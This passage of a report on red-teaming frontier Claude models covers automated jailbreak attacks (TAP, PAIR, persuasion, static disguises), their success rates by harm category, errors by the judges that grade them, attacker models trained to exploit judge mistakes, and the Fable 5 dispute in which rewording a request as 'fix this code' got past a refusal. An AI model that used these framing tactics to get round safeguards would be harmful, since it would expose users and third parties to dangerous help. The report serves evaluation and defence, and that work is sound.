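Anthropic also ran Anvil on a Claude model with its safeguards on. The safeguards blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of those at the first request. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore find it hard to use Claude to attack Claude. They could instead use an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can train it not to refuse, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attackers. But such a model would probably be a weaker attacker than the best Claude models, and Anvil depends heavily on the strength of the model it runs on.

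The same safeguards also hinder honest outside researchers. If a university team built its own Anvil from the public version of Claude, Claude's refusals to attack could make the target look safe, as in MultiTurnPSB. If the team used a weaker model instead, it could report only a lower limit on what a stronger attacker might do.

Outside testers therefore need special access, and some have it. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expanding a programme in which vetted security professionals test its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave American and British government testers prototypes of its safeguards before launch, along with versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected.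 With access to both, a tester can tell whether an attack failed because the classifier blocked it or because the model couldn't do the task. Anthropic found that this deeper access helped testers discover more sophisticated weaknesses.

However, Anthropic decides who gets such access, and it designed and graded the comparisons between Anvil and people. When Anthropic first announced the biology result, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* pointed out that the company had presented no independent validation. One of the government institutes could help validate the result by running its own attacker on the same 24 pairings, with the same number of requests and its own judge.

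## An outside test of two Claude models and the problem of grading

In June 2026 a laboratory independent of Anthropic, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin, published a test of two Claude models. Nicola Franco, who heads the laboratory, reports in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that an attacker model, without human help, got 1,620 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8 and 702 from Claude Fable 5. When Franco later had a different panel of judges grade the same attacks, the totals fell to 1,315 and 620.

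### Four kinds of attack on 7,826 requests

The 7,826 harmful requests cover ten categories and 55 subcategories. Franco had only black-box access to the targets. The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Franco used four families of attack:

- TAP, the tree search, ran for up to three rounds per request.
- PAIR ran eight conversations in parallel, with up to 12 attempts in each.
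- Persuasion put the request in a single message, using techniques like those Zeng and colleagues tested, and never saw the target's reply.
- Static disguises applied six fixed changes to each request, such as encoding it, splitting it up or presenting it as an encyclopaedia article.

A fast scorer graded the replies during the attacks, and its scores determined when TAP and PAIR stopped. Three other models (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) then regraded every apparent success. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least two of the three rated the reply harmful.

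| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 901 of 7,826 (11.5%) | 477 of 7,826 (6.1%) |
| PAIR | 347 of 4,346 (8.0%) | 162 of 3,766 (4.3%) |
| Persuasion | 287 of 7,826 (3.7%) | 42 of 7,826 (0.5%) |
| Static disguises | 85 of 46,956 (0.18%) | 21 of 46,956 (0.04%) |

The results for TAP, the strongest attack, varied widely between categories:

| Category | TAP on Opus 4.8 | TAP on Fable 5 |
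|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 27.6% | 13.7% |
| Crime and economic harm | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Hate speech, insults and discrimination | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Physical safety | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Misinformation and politics | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Privacy | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Advice and manipulation | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Intellectual property | 3.0% | 2.6% |

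PAIR did even better than TAP on cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 (16.6%), but also failed almost completely on those to Fable 5 (0.3%). Anthropic had put special effort into Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which may explain the difference.

A software fault stopped the PAIR run against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, so Franco calls its 162 successes and 4.3% success rate lower bounds. The count is certainly a lower bound, because further attempts could only have added to it. The rate could have risen or fallen, but it would probably have risen, because TAP succeeded on about 7.9% of requests to Fable 5 in the five categories that PAIR never reached, compared with about 4.5% in the five that PAIR almost completely covered.

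### Why TAP beat the static disguises

The first table exaggerates TAP's lead because each TAP attempt is a search with many prompts, while each static attempt is a single prompt. But even if all 85 static successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the six disguises together would have succeeded on only 1.1% of requests, about a tenth of TAP's rate.

Franco's explanation is that safety training now covers the well-known disguises, and a fixed disguise can't change when the target refuses. The successful attacks used plain language and gave the request an innocent setting, such as authorised security testing. A filter that looks for encodings or odd text would miss them.

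Learning from refusals explains only part of TAP's success. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came in the first round, before the attacker had any refusal to learn from. TAP also has a model write each prompt for the particular request, and it gets several tries. Persuasion, which sends one tailored message and gets no feedback, also succeeded about 20 times as often per attempt as the static disguises against Opus 4.8.

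### Judges make mistakes in both directions

A judge can flag a harmless reply (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). False positives often come from replies that begin "Sure, here is" and then say nothing dangerous. False negatives can come from replies that open with a refusal and then give the forbidden help. In one reply that Franco read, the model declined to assist with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak, though a victim of abuse might find the list useful.

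In the revised version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco replaced the three judges with five from different companies and required four to agree. One of the original three had confirmed 99–100% of the replies it graded, so a reply needed only one more vote to count. Most counts fell under the new panel. For example, TAP's rate on child-safety requests to Opus 4.8 dropped from 27.6% to 18.6%. But PAIR's count against Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177, so the first panel had also rejected some replies that the second counted as harmful.

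The revision also tested Fable 5.1, Fable 5's successor. The next table combines TAP and persuasion, the two families that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Judges who must call a reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the published rule) | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
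| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Opus 4.8's success rate is over seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest. The rule in the last row counts a reply as harmful only if all five judges agree, and much of the drop there is due to one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which labeled only 20% of the replies harmful. The other four each labeled between 58% and 67% harmful.

The fast scorer made far more mistakes than the panels. The five judges confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8, which implies that the scorer had wrongly reported about 1,800 successes in 4,346 searches. As in the test of TAP with a weak judge, many of those searches may have stopped too early. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes a related problem in conversations, where a wrong verdict on one turn changes what the attacker tries next.

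The panel also read only the replies the scorer had flagged as jailbreaks, so it could remove false positives but not find jailbreaks the scorer had missed. For this reason Franco calls all the published rates lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the panel's own false positives are fewer than the jailbreaks the scorer missed, and Franco has not had people check enough replies to establish whether this is the case.

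### How a small error rate can produce most of the successes

False positives matter most when the target is robust, because nearly all of its replies are harmless and each one is a chance for the judge to raise a false alarm. Let π be the share of replies that are really harmful, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The reported success rate m is then

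m = πs + (1 − π)f.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. A tester uses it on 10,000 replies from each of two targets:

| | Weak target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5,000 | 50 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 4,500 | 45 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 150 | 299 |
| Reported success rate | 46.5% | 3.4% |
| Share of reported successes that are false | 3% | 87% |

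The judge is adequate for the weak target but nearly useless for the robust one. If the developer fixed every remaining weakness in the robust target, its reported rate would fall only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

π = (m − f)/(s − f).

With f = 3%, this gives the correct rate of 0.5% for the robust target. But a tester who believed f was 2.5% would get 1.1%, more than twice the true rate. For a robust target, the tester must therefore measure f very precisely, which takes many human labels.

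Real judges can be as inaccurate as the one in this example. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an automatic judge flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, and people agreed with it on only 1,437 of them. The researchers recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. Precision varies by target (97% and 13% in the two columns above), so testers have to measure it separately for each one.

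Multiplying by precision corrects only for false positives. One judge that Gao tested had a recall of 0.06, meaning it caught only 6% of harmful replies. The attack success rates based on its grades were already far too low, and multiplying by precision would lower them further. To correct for both kinds of error, a tester has to multiply by precision and divide by recall. Gao recommends that researchers publish both measures, based on a sample that people have labelled.

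Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly flag 3% of harmless replies, independently, at least two will flag the same reply only about 0.26% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 3%. *ATTCK-R* warns that errors are probably correlated in practice, since a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with a similar structure.

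### Training an attacker to please a faulty judge

A judge's mistakes can do more damage when its verdicts train the attacker. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which trains an attacker model against the safeguards around financial chatbots.

In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. The judge scores how well the target kept to its policy, and the attacker's reward r is higher when the target did worse. The training program then compares each attack with the others for the same goal:

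A = (r − μ)/(σ + 0.1),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the 12 rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose the target resists all 12 attacks, but the judge wrongly gives one of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The false success gets an A of about 2.4 and each of the others gets about −0.2, so the attacker learns to write more attacks like the false success. Against a robust target, the group may contain no real success to compete with it.

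The bank's researchers found two kinds of false success. In one task, the attacker has to disguise a particular piece of personal data, such as a phone number, so that a detector misses it. The attacker can appear to succeed by leaving the number out or changing a digit, but then the detector is right to find nothing. In the second kind, the target breaks a different rule from the one being tested. In the paper's invented example, the goal is a cake recipe, but the target reveals someone's email address and phone number.

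The remedy for the first kind is to check that the exact data is still in the attack before giving a reward. On 800 of the attacker's prompts, an older language-model check wrongly accepted 13.5% of those without the data. Jev, a model specialised for yes-or-no decisions, wrongly accepted 2.5% and rejected 3.0% of the valid ones.

For the second kind, the researchers tell the judge which rule the attack is meant to break and have it reject any success that falls under another rule. The bank's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, still made mistakes. The researchers picked out 274 supposed successes whose written explanations looked doubtful, and one researcher read each case and confirmed that none had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274 (81%).

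A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100% on that test, so Jev's other results matter too. In a general sample, Jev rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited. It rejected a much larger share of the known false successes, but it may also have rejected many real ones. The researchers also trained a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. But Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes, and the researchers didn't test it on the 274 cases.

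The 274 cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how common false successes are. The researchers also didn't test whether a better judge produces a better attacker, or show that their attacker had learned to exploit Opus's mistakes. But attackers did learn to exploit grading mistakes in the studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Padmakumar and colleagues.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Even a judge that applies its instructions perfectly needs a definition of success, and in June 2026 people disagreed publicly about whether anyone had jailbroken Fable 5. Soon after Anthropic released the model on 9 June, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about explosives, chemistry and cyberattacks. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5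 and that the rest contained only general public information. In its view, talking the model out of a refusal is not a real jailbreak unless the attack also gets past the separate classifiers and produces meaningful help with something like a bioweapon.

The second dispute had much larger consequences. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it repaired the flaws when they asked it to "fix this code". The model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws in someone else's software.

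Amazon reported this to the White House. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking, who said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. On 12 June the government banned foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

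Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, wrote that defenders need this kind of help. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the ban.

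The government lifted the ban on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

The two sides defined a successful jailbreak differently. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it, which most studies of jailbreaks would count as a success. But the published evidence doesn't show that the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. Because Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wide safety margin, a reworded request can get past them without producing anything dangerous. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and the expert it chose, so it deserves some caution.

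### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four dimensions:

| Dimension | A high score means that |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts help that existing tools can't |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
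| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the four scores sets a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores are. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

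Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious just before then, but today it would get level 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would also get level 0, even though it was very easy to use. That score makes sense as a measure of the danger one model adds. But as more companies release capable models with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak gets a lower score, and each company can cite the others' models as a reason not to fix its own.

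AI4I's judges decided only whether a reply was harmful, so a vague description of a cyberattack could count as much as working ransomware. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* even counted instructions that wouldn't work, if the model was trying to comply. These standards are reasonable for testing whether a model follows its rules, but neither study's success rate measures how much damage the replies could do.

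### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they measure quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would not show that the new treatment is better. Studies of jailbreaks often make similar comparisons between success rates based on different requests, numbers of attempts or definitions of success.

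On Opus 4.8, TAP succeeded on 11.5% of AI4I's requests, while Anthropic's own attacker before Anvil succeeded in 56.6% of its attempts on a different set of tasks. The corresponding figures for Fable 5 were much closer, at 6.1% and 5.4%. Because the two tests used different attackers and tasks, the gap for Opus 4.8 doesn't cast doubt on either result, and the similar figures for Fable 5 don't make either one more reliable.

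Comparisons within one study are safer. Franco ran TAP, persuasion and the static disguises on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with the same requests, attacker and judges. Fable 5 was harder to break under every voting rule, which is good evidence that it resists these attacks better. Part of its advantage is that it gave no reply to 44% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that did get a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often on both models (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5 does better than Opus 4.8 under TAP mostly because it refuses more often. But refusing a harmful request is a real form of protection, and the two models may have answered different requests. AI4I didn't test whether Fable 5 also refuses too many harmless requests.

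Using the same judges for every target doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because a judge may misread one model's style more often than another's. Franco argues that the panel's biases shift all the rates in the same direction and leave the gaps between models unchanged. But Opus 4.8 ranks as easier to break than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough, and as harder to break if three must agree.

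Franco also switched to a newer attacker model before testing Fable 5.1, which makes the results hard to compare with those for Fable 5. Persuasion attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% against Fable 5, but some of that increase could come from a better attacker. Franco is more confident about the direction of the change than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the change of attacker mattered, but Franco has not done this.
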